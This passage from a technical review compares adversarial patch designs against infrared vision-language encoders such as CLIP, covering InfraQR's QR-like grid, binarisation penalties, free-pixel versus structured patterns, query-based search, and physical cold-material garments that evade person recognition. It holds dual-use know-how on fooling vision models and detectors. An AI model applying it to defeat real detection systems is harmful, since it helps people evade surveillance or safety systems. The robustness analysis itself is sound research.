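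*Gradient-based inverse lithography for EUV masks via the waveguide method* (Es'kin and Ivanov, 2026) uses almost the same recipe as InfraQR to design masks for extreme ultraviolet light. It passes each value through a sigmoid, penalises ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the density of light-absorbing material, and optimises with Adam. But it then rounds the result at 0.5 and runs the simulation again on the binary mask. For one absorbing material, rounding made the central peak of light brighter, so the gap was negative in at least one respect.

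These studies show that the rounding gap can be large, negligible or favourable, but their numbers do not carry over to vision models. A lithographic coating's threshold hides small errors in the light, whereas InfraQR deliberately stops right beside an image classifier's decision boundary, where small errors can change the label.

### Adding the penalty late

Mask designers also found the drawback that may explain InfraQR's result at a weight of 0.1. Poonawala and Milanfar (2007) describe it in a second paper, where they write the penalty as 1 − (2m − 1)² for a mask value m. Multiplied out, this is 4m(1 − m), InfraQR's penalty times four. (They also add it up over all pixels instead of averaging, so their weights and InfraQR's are not comparable.)

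Their masks start as a copy of the circuit, with every pixel at 0 or 1. Some of the best masks need small extra bars in areas that start at 0. To add a bar, the software has to raise pixels from 0 through grey to 1, and the penalty resists the first step. They therefore first optimise the mask without the penalty, then add the penalty in a second stage. InfraQR reduces this problem by starting its cells close to mid-grey, where the penalty is weakest, but it keeps the penalty's weight constant throughout.

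Engineers who design mechanical parts face the same choice in topology optimisation, where software computes which regions of a block should be solid and which empty. The density of each region can usually vary between 0 and 1 during optimisation. *The homogenization method for topology optimization of structures* (2019) adds the penalty θ(1 − θ) on the density θ only after the unpenalised design has converged. Alternatively, it replaces each density with (1 − cos(πθ)) / 2, which turns 0.7 into 0.79 and 0.3 into 0.21, and then continues the optimisation.

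The exact shape of the penalty can also vary. *Electrode and electroactive polymer layout design using topology optimization* (2024) first passes the densities through a smooth step function. Because intermediate values can survive this step, it adds a penalty that is, apart from a small constant, 4ρ(1 − ρ) raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the familiar penalty. A power of one half raises the penalty at a density of 0.99 from 0.04 to 0.20, so it pushes nearly binary values toward 0 or 1 much more strongly. The small constant keeps the slope from becoming infinite at 0 and 1.

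### Other ways to get two values

A penalty discourages greys but leaves the pattern continuous. One alternative is to steepen the sigmoid during optimisation. A cell with z = 0.1 has a brightness of 0.62 with a factor of 5, 0.82 with InfraQR's factor of 15, and 0.99 with a factor of 50. Starting with a gentle curve lets cells switch easily between dark and light before the steeper curve removes most greys. Cells with z close to zero can still stay grey. At z = 0.01, even a factor of 50 gives a brightness of only 0.62.

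Results from engineering support this. *On smooth or 0/1 designs of the fixed-mesh element-based topology optimization* (2020) raises the steepness step by step, but two of its finished designs still contained 12 and 6 intermediate elements. *A variational approach to the inverse photolithography problem* (2014) tightens several settings after every 60 rounds, including those for a penalty on intermediate values. It then thresholds the mask at one half, though the mask is usually already binary by then.

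Zhu and colleagues took a different approach to the thermal garment in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*. For each cell, the software adjusts π, the probability that the cell is white. In every round it draws random noise and computes a value with the Gumbel-softmax. With only two options, the formula simplifies to:

value = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log(π / (1 − π)) + noise) / 0.1))

The noise is the difference between two random draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail on one side. Dividing by 0.1 makes the value change steeply with the noise. If π is 0.6, the value is 0.98 when the noise is 0 and 0.003 when the noise is −1. At this π, the value is above 0.5 in exactly 60% of draws. Even for a cell with π at 0.5, the value is below 0.05 or above 0.95 in about 85% of draws.

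The detector therefore receives mostly black and white patterns throughout the optimisation, whereas InfraQR's encoder starts with a field of greys. The value still changes smoothly with π, so the software can compute a gradient. However, a cell can randomly be white in one round and black in the next, which makes the gradients noisier.

Zhu and colleagues round every value at 0.5 for the attack itself, so their results are for exactly binary patterns and already include any loss from rounding. They compare the soft and rounded patterns only in a picture, where the two look alike, so the size of any such loss is unknown here as well.

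Their loss also includes a penalty on cell values, but its purpose is to lower the average probability of black, because every black cell needs a piece of insulation. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 reduced the share of black cells from 52.0% to 44.3% and weakened the attack only slightly, with the drop in the detector's average precision going from 89.2% to 87.2%. A penalty on the cells need not weaken the attack much if many different patterns work about equally well.

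With straight-through gradients, the software keeps a hidden continuous value for each cell but rounds it before every run of the model, so the model only receives black and white cells. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would normally leave the software without a gradient, so the method treats the slope as 1 when it works backwards through the network. Because the optimisation uses rounded patterns throughout, there is no gap at the end between the optimised pattern and its rounded version. However, the gradient is no longer the true one. If a cell's hidden value falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the gradient calculation treats this as a change of 0.02, although the cell the model receives has changed from white to black. Cells near the threshold may flip back and forth for a long time.

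### The non-printability score with two colours

The non-printability score is closely related to InfraQR's penalty. Sharif and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. There are two versions of its formula.

The original non-printability score, as Eykholt and colleagues write it in the supplemental material to their stop sign paper, multiplies the distances from a pixel's colour to every colour in a list of printable ones. The product is zero if the pixel matches any colour on the list. Suppose the list contains only black and white. A grey pixel of brightness P is at distance P from black and 1 − P from white, so its score is P(1 − P). If the software measures distance across three colour channels, both distances grow by a factor of √3 and the score becomes 3P(1 − P), which only changes the weight. For grey pixels, binary regularisation is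 therefore the original non-printability score with only black and white on the list.

Thys and colleagues instead use the distance to the nearest printable colour, which for black and white is the smaller of P and 1 − P. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) attributes a squared form of this distance to Sharif and colleagues, although their own formula is the product. The difference matters because the versions push hardest at different brightness levels. The table shows the size of the slope with respect to brightness for a cell moving towards white.

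| Brightness | Product | Nearest colour | Nearest colour, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The nearest-colour versions push a cell firmly as soon as it is off the middle, so they can commit it to a side before the attack has had much influence. The product holds back until the cell has moved and then presses harder. That suits an attacker who wants the model's gradients to choose the pattern. (In InfraQR, the flat ends of the sigmoid then weaken this final pressure.)

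With more colours, the nearest-colour version has another weakness. Its gradient depends only on the nearest ink, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They use a smoothed minimum, in which the two nearest inks both pull on the colour. Halfway between two inks the pulls cancel, just as the product's slope is zero at mid-grey.

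Shrestha and colleagues also tested how a limited palette affects an attack. They designed decals for vehicle roofs, to be photographed from above, and measured a printer's colours by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. They optimised two patches with identical settings, one using the printer's colours and the other using evenly spaced digital colours, and repeated the comparison with three random seeds. In simulation, the printer's colours made the attack stronger on three of six ordinary segmentation models, which label each pixel of an image. They made it weaker on a segmentation model that takes text prompts and on two of four object detectors.

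Shrestha and colleagues tried palettes of 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 inks and found no consistent trend in attack strength with the number of colours. Palettes that matched in number, lightness and saturation but differed in hue produced net success rates from 0.035 to 0.136. Within the range they tested, the choice of colours mattered more than the number, but they did not try a palette of only two inks.

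## Can a restricted pattern be stronger than a free one?

A grid of black and white cells rules out most of the patterns that could fill the same square. If such grids are unusually disruptive, having fewer options must somehow help the attacker. Showing that a grid beats random noise doesn't establish this, because almost any optimised pattern should beat random noise.

### Why optimised patterns beat random ones

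Suppose a linear model's score depends equally on n cells, all starting at mid-grey. For each cell, one of black or white raises the score by one unit and the other lowers it by one. An optimised pattern uses the colour that raises the score in every cell, so it gains n units. In a random pattern, each cell is equally likely to add or subtract a unit, so the total averages zero and its typical size is only √n. With InfraQR's 294 free cells, the optimised pattern changes the score by 294 units and a random one typically changes it by about 17, so the optimised pattern is about 17 times as strong. A random pattern also lowers the score about half the time.

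In this calculation, the ratio would be the same whether the cells formed a grid or lay scattered across the image. The advantage comes from optimisation and grows with the number of free values. With 1,369 free pixels, the ratio would be 37.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this reasoning to explain why changes too faint to notice can fool a classifier. They also tested whether adding random noise to the training images would protect a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network trained with noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for one trained normally. Training on adversarial images cut the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise helps little because it almost never resembles the changes that fool a network.

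A similar rule holds for many real networks, even though they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a random change must be about √d times as large as the smallest harmful one to alter the label, where d is the number of input values. They assumed that the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply, and their experiments on deep networks matched the proof's estimates well. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

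The factor of 17 is still only a rough guide. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more non-linear in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts an assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. However, that study counted the linear pieces a network's output passes through along a line, and the slope may change only slightly from one piece to the next.

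### What a grid costs

A free-pixel patch can reproduce any grid of the same size, so:

best result with a grid ≤ best result with free pixels

Restricting a patch, for example by fixing the corner squares or forbidding greys, can never raise the best achievable result against any model. This assumes that the restricted and free patches have the same size, position and range of brightness, and that the attacker judges both on the same images.

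The size of the loss depends on whether neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Suppose a cell covers four mid-grey pixels with gradients of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Turning all four white is the best choice with or without a grid, and it gains 0.4. If the gradients are instead 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, turning two pixels white and two black still gains 0.4 without a grid. With the grid, all four must be the same colour, and the best choice, white, gains only 0.1.

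Fawzi and colleagues also calculated how much larger a change must be when the restriction is chosen at random. If the attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d, the smallest harmful change becomes about √(d/m) times as large. With 294 directions out of 1,369, it is 2.2 times as large. With 1% of the directions, it is only ten times as large. A grid should require less of an increase than a random restriction of the same size if neighbouring gradients tend to be similar, as they often are in photographs.

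Despite this disadvantage, a grid can be more effective than a free pattern because it is easier to find, transfers better to other images and models, or works better when captured by a camera.

### Typical patterns and best patterns

The inequality applies only to the best pattern of each kind. A randomly chosen grid could be more disruptive than randomly chosen pixels even though the best grid is weaker than the best arrangement of pixels.

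Co and colleagues found such a difference with two kinds of procedural noise: Perlin noise, which has wavy light and dark bands, and Gabor noise, which scatters copies of a small striped blob across the image. They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind with random settings and added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how often Inception v3 gave a wrong label.

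| Added noise | Wrong labels, median pattern | Wrong labels, strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | Not applicable |
| Random pixels | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 57.7% | 73.2% |

The network already mislabelled 22.3% of the unaltered photographs, so random noise added about 5 percentage points to the error rate, while the median Perlin pattern added about 35. Random noise was tried 10,000 times instead of 1,000, but its best result was still far below that of the median Gabor pattern.

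Structure of any kind is not enough, though. The weakest Gabor pattern produced 24.7% wrong labels, fewer than the typical random one.

The same Perlin patterns also affected the object detector YOLOv3. Three quarters of them cut its mean average precision by half or more, while random noise left it at about 0.34.

A calculation in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) suggests one reason a restricted pattern can be stronger. Suppose all 16 pixels in a 4 by 4 block have the same gradient, so each contributes 1 unit of effect. If each pixel moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 4 units. If they all move together, the total is 16 units, though whether it helps or hurts the attack is still random. Patterns with broad areas of one value therefore tend to have larger effects. When a photograph is already close to being mislabelled,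 a larger random effect is more likely to change its label.

Co and colleagues favour another, compatible explanation. The early layers of convolutional networks contain many filters that respond to stripes and blobs, and procedural noise is full of both. They note that their textures resemble faint patterns other researchers designed to disturb those layers. They did not test the explanation by altering the filters.

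Perlin noise is still used as an attack. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel, so every pixel's value rises or falls by the same amount. The added texture therefore has only two values, like a QR code, but its regions are curved instead of square.

### Searching without gradients

Structure helps most clearly when the attacker has no gradients and must search by trial and error. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images from scratch that networks would confidently assign to a given class. In each generation, their software mutated an image and kept the result if the network's confidence in some class exceeded the previous record for that class.

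For irregular images, the software mutated each of the 196,608 colour values independently. For regular images, it evolved a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. Functions in this network, such as sine waves, produce repetition and symmetry, so a single mutation can change the whole picture in an orderly way.

The regular images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations against AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, while the irregular ones reached 21.59% after 20,000. The extra generations may have helped the irregular images less than it seems, because the chance of mutating each value started at 10% and halved every 1,000 generations. If that schedule ran throughout, the software changed fewer than one value per image on average after generation 15,000.

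Two further results indicate that the irregular images reached lower confidence because evolution usually failed to find strong free-pixel patterns, although such patterns existed. On handwritten digits, which have only 784 pixels, both kinds of image reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. When Nguyen and colleagues used gradients instead of evolution on ImageNet, changing pixels freely from an almost uniform starting image, they produced images with 99.99% confidence.

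Other attackers estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. The simplest method changes one value at a time and records the effect, which would take 268,204 queries for a single gradient of a 299-by-299-pixel colour image, compared with 295 for a grid of 294 cells. But attackers often need much less than a full gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found that one step fooled a classifier on more than 60% of images when a random 20% of the gradient's signs were set correctly and the rest were chosen at random.

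Ilyas and colleagues also confirmed that nearby pixels tend to have similar gradients, and used this to search over square tiles. Their method already reused information from earlier steps. Adding the tiles cut its failure rate on Inception v3 from 11.6% to 4.6%, and reduced the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,781 to 1,117.

The Square Attack makes even simpler changes. It starts with faint vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each round it picks a square at a random position, raises or lowers each colour channel throughout the square by the permitted amount, and keeps the change if the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared different shapes on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50.

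| Shape of each change | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 339 | 53 |
| Rectangle | 93 | 16 |
| Square | 73 | 11 |

Every version eventually fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly, so using squares could not raise the final success rate. It did make the search more than four times as fast as using scattered pixels. Squares also restrict the finished pattern much less than a grid does, because overlapping squares can leave details smaller than any single square.

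The argument for squares comes from how convolutional filters work. A 3 by 3 filter's output can change most when all nine pixels under it change. If an attacker may alter 16 pixels, a 4 by 4 square completely covers the filter in four positions, while a 2 by 8 rectangle never does. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most such positions.

This argument concerns the largest possible change, which may differ from the actual one. An edge filter with negative weights on the left and equal positive weights on the right does not respond when the same amount is added to every pixel under it, so it responds only at the border of the square. Similar gradients among neighbouring pixels probably explain more of the benefit of changing a whole square together than this argument does.

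### Where the restriction starts to hurt

Co and colleagues also compared a narrow search with a wider one on the same images and network. The narrow search adjusted the four settings of a Perlin texture separately for each image. The wider search used the tile-based method from Ilyas and colleagues, which has far more possible patterns.

| Maximum queries per image | Success with Perlin texture | Success with wider search |
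|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.6% | 36.7% |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 73.6% |
| 10,000 | Not tested | 96.9% |

The restricted pattern did far better when queries were few. But ten times as many queries raised its success rate by only 1.2 points, and the wider search exceeded that rate when it had 10,000 queries. Co and colleagues suggest that the limited range of Perlin textures limits how often the attack can succeed. As the inequality predicts, the restriction helps the attacker in a short search but becomes a disadvantage in a longer one.

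Most of the benefit came from choosing Perlin textures. Drawing their settings at random also succeeded on 91.6% of images when the attacker could try up to 1,000 patterns, although it needed about 36 queries per success instead of 7 or 8.

These savings matter little to InfraQR, because it has the surrogate's weights and can calculate the gradient for 1,369 pixels in one backward pass, as it can for 294 cells. But a gradient search can end at a mediocre pattern, so a restriction might still help. When Woo and Lee penalised differences between neighbouring pixels in their car patch, the patch's effect on the detector more than doubled. Their attack used gradients throughout, so it is the best evidence here that limiting detail can help even an attacker with full access to the model. However, a penalty is a milder restriction than a grid, because it still allows fine detail where the gain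 is large enough.

### Other images, other models and cameras

A patch with many free values can exploit peculiarities of the images and model that the attacker used to build it. Reducing the number of free values may force the patch to rely on weaknesses that other images and models share. It would then do worse on the original images and model but better on others.

Results from Co and colleagues fit this account. A Perlin texture tuned on as few as 50 photographs caused wrong labels on 78.0% of those and 71.4% of 5,000 others. One Perlin pattern caused wrong labels 86.7% of the time on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 73.2% on Inception v3. But the researchers did not tune free-pixel perturbations on the same 50 photographs, so the experiment does not establish that having fewer values was the reason.

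*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) compares two textures from computer graphics with gradient attacks that can change each pixel freely. Simplex noise is a relative of Perlin noise, and Worley noise colours each pixel by its distance from the nearest of a set of random points. Neither texture was optimised against any model, yet they made VGG-19 mislabel 61.2% and 62.1% of images, respectively. Three gradient attacks built on Inception v3 succeeded about 90% of the time on that model, but only 29.2% to 40.0% of the time on VGG-19.

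The weakest of those gradient attacks may not have transferred at all. VGG-19's error rate under that attack was 29.2%, about the same as the 29.4% Co and colleagues measured on unaltered ImageNet photographs, so beating this attack is not much of an achievement.

The gradient attacks also made a separate perturbation for each image, whereas the textures were universal. Yan and colleagues ran a fairer test against universal perturbations with free pixels, using a slightly smaller limit on the changes. Worley noise produced 56.0% wrong labels, Simplex noise 55.2%, and the best free-pixel perturbation 54.3%, so most of the gap disappeared. Matching an optimised perturbation without any optimisation is still impressive, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that structure improves transfer.

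Nguyen and colleagues also tested transfer between networks. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the regular images evolved against GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes. They did not report the same test for irregular images.

Camera lenses blur fine detail but preserve large cells, which is the most intuitive argument for structured patterns. But if the attacker includes blur in the optimisation, the best free-pixel patch is at least as strong as the best grid on blurred images, because free pixels can copy any grid. The same holds for transfer when the attacker optimises over several surrogate models at once. A restriction can then help only by making the search easier or by guarding against distortions and models that the attacker left out.

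InfraQR's cells are less than two pixels wide, so its structure would give it little protection from blur. A structured pattern that hasn't been optimised may also lose its effect when filmed. The random thermal "QR code" lost nearly all its advantage over plain insulation in filmed tests.

### What carries over to transformers

The experiments on evolved images, procedural noise and the Square Attack used convolutional networks, while InfraQR attacks Vision Transformer encoders. This difference matters more for some of the arguments than for others.

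The inequality applies to every model. The benefit of moving neighbouring pixels together depends on whether their gradients agree. They may agree as much in transformers as in convolutional networks, but this needs measuring. The argument about filters is the least likely to carry over to transformers unchanged. A Vision Transformer processes each 14-pixel square once, as a token, instead of sliding a small filter across the image, so an altered square that fits exactly inside a token may have a different effect from one of the same size that straddles four tokens.

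Yan and colleagues tested one network with a form of attention, a convolutional network that learns to give some of its filters' outputs more weight than others. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the strongest Simplex noise made this network mislabel 21.9% of the images, compared with 39.0% for ResNet-50. They suggest that attention may improve robustness. But this network does not compare tokens from different parts of the image, as a transformer does, so the result is little help in predicting how CLIP would respond.

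InfraQR shows that a coarse grid can fool transformers, but it does not show whether a pattern with unrestricted pixels would have done better. Comparisons published in 2026 come closer to answering that question for vision-language models.

### Do the corner squares help?

In the linear model with equally influential cells, an InfraQR pattern with all 441 cells free would gain 441 units. Fixing the 147 cells of the three corner anchors in a layout unrelated to the gradients would leave 294 units from the free cells, plus or minus about 12 from the anchors, which would weaken the attack by about a third. The restricted pattern would equal the free one only if all 147 fixed cells had the colours that optimisation would have chosen, on every image.

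That is implausible, so if the anchors help, they must do something that the linear model leaves out. They might, for example, add strong edges, activate the network's learned representation of a QR code, or draw an unusual amount of its attention.

The simplest explanation is that black and white squares have strong edges, which vision models respond to. If so, stripes or other high-contrast shapes in the same corners should work equally well. Edges can be disruptive. The Square Attack starts with vertical stripes, which were so effective against one version of VGG-16 that the median number of queries was 1. But thinner bands, and therefore more edges, do not always make a pattern stronger. Co and colleagues found that, on ordinary networks, thinner bands tended to make Perlin noise more effective, while wider bands tended to make Gabor noise more effective.

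The anchors also have fewer edges than random cells typically would. A 7 by 7 square has 84 pairs of neighbouring cells. In an anchor, 32 of these pairs have one black and one white cell, compared with an average of 42 in a random black and white square. An attacker who only wanted more edges would do better to replace the anchors with random cells. Anchors do have longer straight edges, so this explanation could still be right if long edges matter more than short ones.

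A second possibility is that CLIP recognises the patch as a QR code. Its training data from the internet probably included pictures of QR codes with matching text. If so, adding InfraQR's patch should move the image's embedding towards that of the sentence "a photo of a QR code". Scrambling each anchor's 33 dark and 16 light cells should remove most of this effect, and a genuine, unoptimised QR code should produce it too.

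Even then, the label might not change. Suppose a patch lowers an image's similarity to "dog" from 0.27 to 0.22 and its similarity to "cat" from 0.24 to 0.19. "Dog" still leads by 0.03. Unless "QR code" is one of the available labels, the concept has to lower the image's similarity to the correct label more than its similarity to rival labels. At about 12 pixels wide, the anchors may also be too small for CLIP to recognise.

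The third candidate explanation is attention capture. In a transformer, a token that receives unusually high attention weights can influence the whole image. If the anchors attract attention, the tokens that contain them should receive higher weights than the patch's other tokens, and replacing the anchors with grey should lower those weights. This resembles the idea behind the toaster sticker, that an adversarial patch is more salient to the network than a real object. But optimised cells might attract attention just as well without anchors, so high weights on the patch as a whole would not show that the anchors are responsible.

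Li and colleagues never removed or altered the anchors, so their study cannot separate these explanations. The optimised thermal garment had no anchors and still worked well, so a QR-like pattern can work without them, at least against a convolutional detector.

InfraQR's software already produces most of the data needed for a first test. Its position search measures the image's similarity to the correct label with a plain grey square in place, and the first round of optimisation measures it again with three anchors and nearly grey cells. Optimisation has had no effect at that point, so the difference between the two measurements is almost entirely due to the anchors.

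A fuller test would free all 441 cells, keep everything else the same, and compare success rates. OpenAI CLIP would be a poor choice because InfraQR already fools it on almost every image, so freeing the anchors could hardly raise the success rate. EVA-CLIP would be a better choice because it is the encoder InfraQR fooled least often, so the success rate could rise or fall measurably.

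## What the comparisons on vision-language models show

Three studies from 2026 compare adversarial patterns on infrared vision-language models, and their results seem to conflict on which structure, if any, works best. In one, InfraQR's grid beat three older infrared patterns. In another, a grid of curved lines beat a QR-like pattern. In the third, a square of free grey pixels beat every structured pattern in the test.

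Two attacks can differ in the patterns they allow, the optimiser that searches for a pattern, the objective that scores it, and its position in the image. Structure is a property of the pattern, so a comparison isolates the effect of structure only if the other three stay the same.

| Comparison | Pattern | Optimiser | Objective | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraQR and older infrared patterns | Differs | Differs | Unclear | Same |
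| Curved grid and adapted "QR Code" | Differs | Unclear | Same | Same |
| Curved grid and free pixels | Differs | Same | Same | Same |
| InfraPatch and older infrared patterns | Differs | Differs | Similar | Differs |
| InfraPatch and the same patch at a random spot | Same | Nearly the same | Same | Differs |

Chengyin Hu is an author of all three studies and of three of the older attacks they use as baselines. This means the teams probably knew how to run the older attacks properly, but also that the studies are not independent checks on one another.

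### How fair InfraQR's baselines are

Li and colleagues compared InfraQR with HCB, which arranges hot and cold blocks; AdvIC, which draws two black curves; and AdvGrid, which draws a grid of lines. For each image, they placed all four patterns at the same border position, chosen using their grey-square test. They attribute the remaining differences mainly to patch structure and optimisation strategy, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

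InfraQR searches by following gradients. AdvIC, which Hu and Shi (2023) present in *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, instead uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the model's scores. This method keeps a group of candidate patterns and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best version so far and towards the best in the whole group. HCB uses the same kind of search.

Using the same position for every pattern makes the comparison cleaner but puts the older patterns at a disadvantage, because they were designed to hide pedestrians from detectors when placed on the body. On that task, AdvIC hid 94.8% of pedestrians from YOLOv3 and an average of 76.8% across six detectors, compared with 37.3% for HCB. HCB also normally searches for the best places to put its blocks, which a fixed square at the edge of the image mostly prevents. InfraQR was designed for the border. AdvIC lowered OpenAI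 CLIP's accuracy by only 11.82 points there, but that is weak evidence of how disruptive curves can be.

The type of model may matter too. AdvIC did worst against DETR, the one transformer-based detector of the six, where it succeeded 33.3% of the time. Three of InfraQR's four targets are large Vision Transformers and the fourth is a smaller one, so AdvIC may have faced a harder kind of model as well as an unfamiliar task. (One detector is thin evidence for this.)

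Hu and Shi also tried other shapes against YOLOv3. Two straight lines succeeded 76.1% of the time, a triangle 83.3%, two curves 94.8% and a circle 97.2%. The circle also needed about a third as many queries as the curves, although Hu and Shi write that the curves did best. The shapes may have covered different areas of the body, so the differences in success may not be due to shape alone.

The InfraQR study also doesn't include a free-pixel patch, a grid without anchors or a random QR pattern as controls. InfraQR's lead therefore shows only that a pattern optimised with gradients for this task beats three patterns borrowed from another task.

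### A curved grid against a "QR Code"

The curved-grid patch of Hu, Dong and colleagues is universal. The software optimises one pattern on images of people and then pastes it onto the person in every image. The attacker cannot compute gradients but can read the encoder's image embeddings, which most commercial systems do not reveal.

The objective does not name a wrong label. The software first collects the embeddings of unaltered images of people, computes their average μ, and finds the main directions in which they vary, for instance with pose or distance. Movement in those directions is normal for a person, so the attack rewards only the rest:

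departure = squared length of the part of (z − μ) outside the normal directions

where z is the embedding of a patched image. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the average for people is (5, 1), and people vary only in the first number. A patch that moves an image to (8, 3) has shifted it by (3, 2). The 3 is normal variation and counts for nothing, so the departure is 2² = 4. Two smaller terms reward the patch for changing which images lie close together and penalise a conspicuous appearance.

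The software searches for the grid's 85 values using a form of differential evolution, which creates new candidates by mixing the values of old ones and keeps those that score better. It works with 50 candidates over 100 generations.

The main test used 300 images of people and 80 possible labels, and any label other than "person" counted as a success.

| Encoder | Curved grid | Adapted "QR Code" | Best other baseline |
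|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33% | 22.67% | 20.33% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.67% | 20.33% | 34.00% |
| MetaCLIP | 34.33% | 19.00% | 20.67% |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.00% | 17.67% | 27.67% |

The "QR Code" baseline comes from the thermal garment that Zhu and colleagues made, so it has no corner squares. The original relied on gradients and repeated across a whole garment, whereas here it was a single patch and the attacker had no access to gradients. Its low scores on OpenAI CLIP are therefore a poor guide to what a well-optimised QR-like grid can do. InfraQR, another "QR" pattern, reduced the accuracy of the same type of encoder to 0.70%.

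Hu, Dong and colleagues credit their lead largely to the objective. But they also state that they adapted the baselines to the same objective, and if so, it cannot explain the gap. The remaining explanations are the pattern and how well the search worked for each pattern.

The gap between the curved grid and the "QR Code" was narrower for text. The grid lowered caption consistency by 15.24 to 19.52 points on a 100-point scale, while the "QR Code" lowered it by 4.44 to 6.92 points.

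### The closest test of structure so far

In the same study, Hu, Dong and colleagues changed only the pattern, replacing the curved grid with free pixels or simpler grids while keeping the images, patch size, position, objective and query budget the same. They also tried the curved grid with a more basic search.

| Version | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved grid | 94.33% | 61.67% | 34.33% | 48.00% |
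| Curved grid, basic search | 76.00% | 54.67% | 30.33% | 46.33% |
| Free pixels | 30.33% | 21.67% | 13.33% | 12.33% |
| Straight lines | 7.00% | 5.00% | 3.67% | 4.33% |
| Random connections | 5.33% | 3.67% | 2.00% | 4.00% |

The curved grid beat free pixels on every encoder, including by 64 points on OpenAI CLIP. This is evidence that structure can help, but only for an attacker without gradients. About 5,000 candidates is reasonable for a search over 85 values but very few for a search over thousands of pixels. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they evolved images, but their free-pixel images became highly effective once they used gradients.

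The other rows are evidence against structure being an advantage in general. The grids with straight lines and random connections are as structured as the curved one, but both did worse than free pixels. If the straight version only keeps every edge straight, the search has 25 on-off choices, which should be easy to explore, so this version probably allows few good patterns. A QR-like grid also has only straight edges, although its cells are filled squares instead of outlines.

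The search did not always find the best curved grid either. A patch optimised on OpenAI CLIP fooled MetaCLIP 51.15% of the time, compared with 34.33% for the patch optimised on MetaCLIP. Another MetaCLIP patch, optimised on a different collection of infrared images, reached 70.21% on the original images. The search missed these stronger patterns, perhaps because its objective rewards departure from normal embeddings instead of wrong labels. MetaCLIP's apparent robustness to the curved grid may be partly due to this failure of the search.

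### Physical results, and why they do not settle the ranking

Hu, Dong and colleagues also made a physical version from cold material, which a person wore under an outer garment. They filmed the wearer with an infrared camera and classified three frames per second, without re-optimising the pattern. The attack succeeded in 70.76% of frames indoors at distances of 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and in 73.96% outdoors at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. They suggest that cluttered outdoor backgrounds made other labels more competitive.

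These are the only physical results in the three studies, and they show that the pattern can still work when it is physically made and filmed. The results are imprecise because the videos lasted only 80 to 90 seconds per scene, or roughly 250 frames each, and neighbouring frames look much alike. The physical test also had no plain or random cold patch for comparison. In the thermal garment study, plain insulation alone lowered a detector's average precision by 22.8%, so some of the effect here may come from the cold material rather than the optimised curves.

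The curved grid's 94.33% isn't directly comparable with InfraQR's near-total success on the same type of encoder, because InfraQR makes a new patch for each image, while the curved grid uses one pattern for all of them. If pattern A works only on images 1 and 2, and pattern B works only on image 3, a per-image attacker can succeed on all three, but a universal attacker must choose one pattern and can succeed on two at most. With equally good optimisation, a universal patch can never beat per-image patches on the same images, so a universal attack with a lower score may be the greater achievement.

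Some of the other differences favour the curved grid and others favour InfraQR. The curved grid had a harder task because it worked without gradients and had to withstand simulated bending and changes of viewpoint. But it sat directly on the person, with a width equal to a quarter of the person's height, while InfraQR had to work from the border. It also had 79 wrong labels to choose from instead of 29. The published scores can't be corrected for these differences.

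### Free pixels against structured patterns

The success rate of InfraPatch, the free-pixel "giraffe" attack by Hu, Lu and colleagues, depended little on patch size. On CLIP, a patch covering about 5% of the image succeeded on 157 of 165 eligible images (95.15%). The rate was 92.73% when the patch covered about 3% of the image and 96.97% when it covered about 7%, a difference of only seven images.

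The structured baselines were HCB, AdvIC and AdvIB, which arranges small cold squares. All three kept their trial-and-error searches.

| Attack | What the search can change | Largest search | CLIP | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCB | A 3 by 3 on-off grid and four positions for it | 300 evaluations | 4.24% | 1.33% | 2.80% |
| AdvIB | Positions and angles of seven black squares | 1,100 evaluations | 7.88% | 3.67% | 6.99% |
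| AdvIC | Shapes and positions of two black curves | 500 evaluations | 9.70% | 7.00% | 14.69% |
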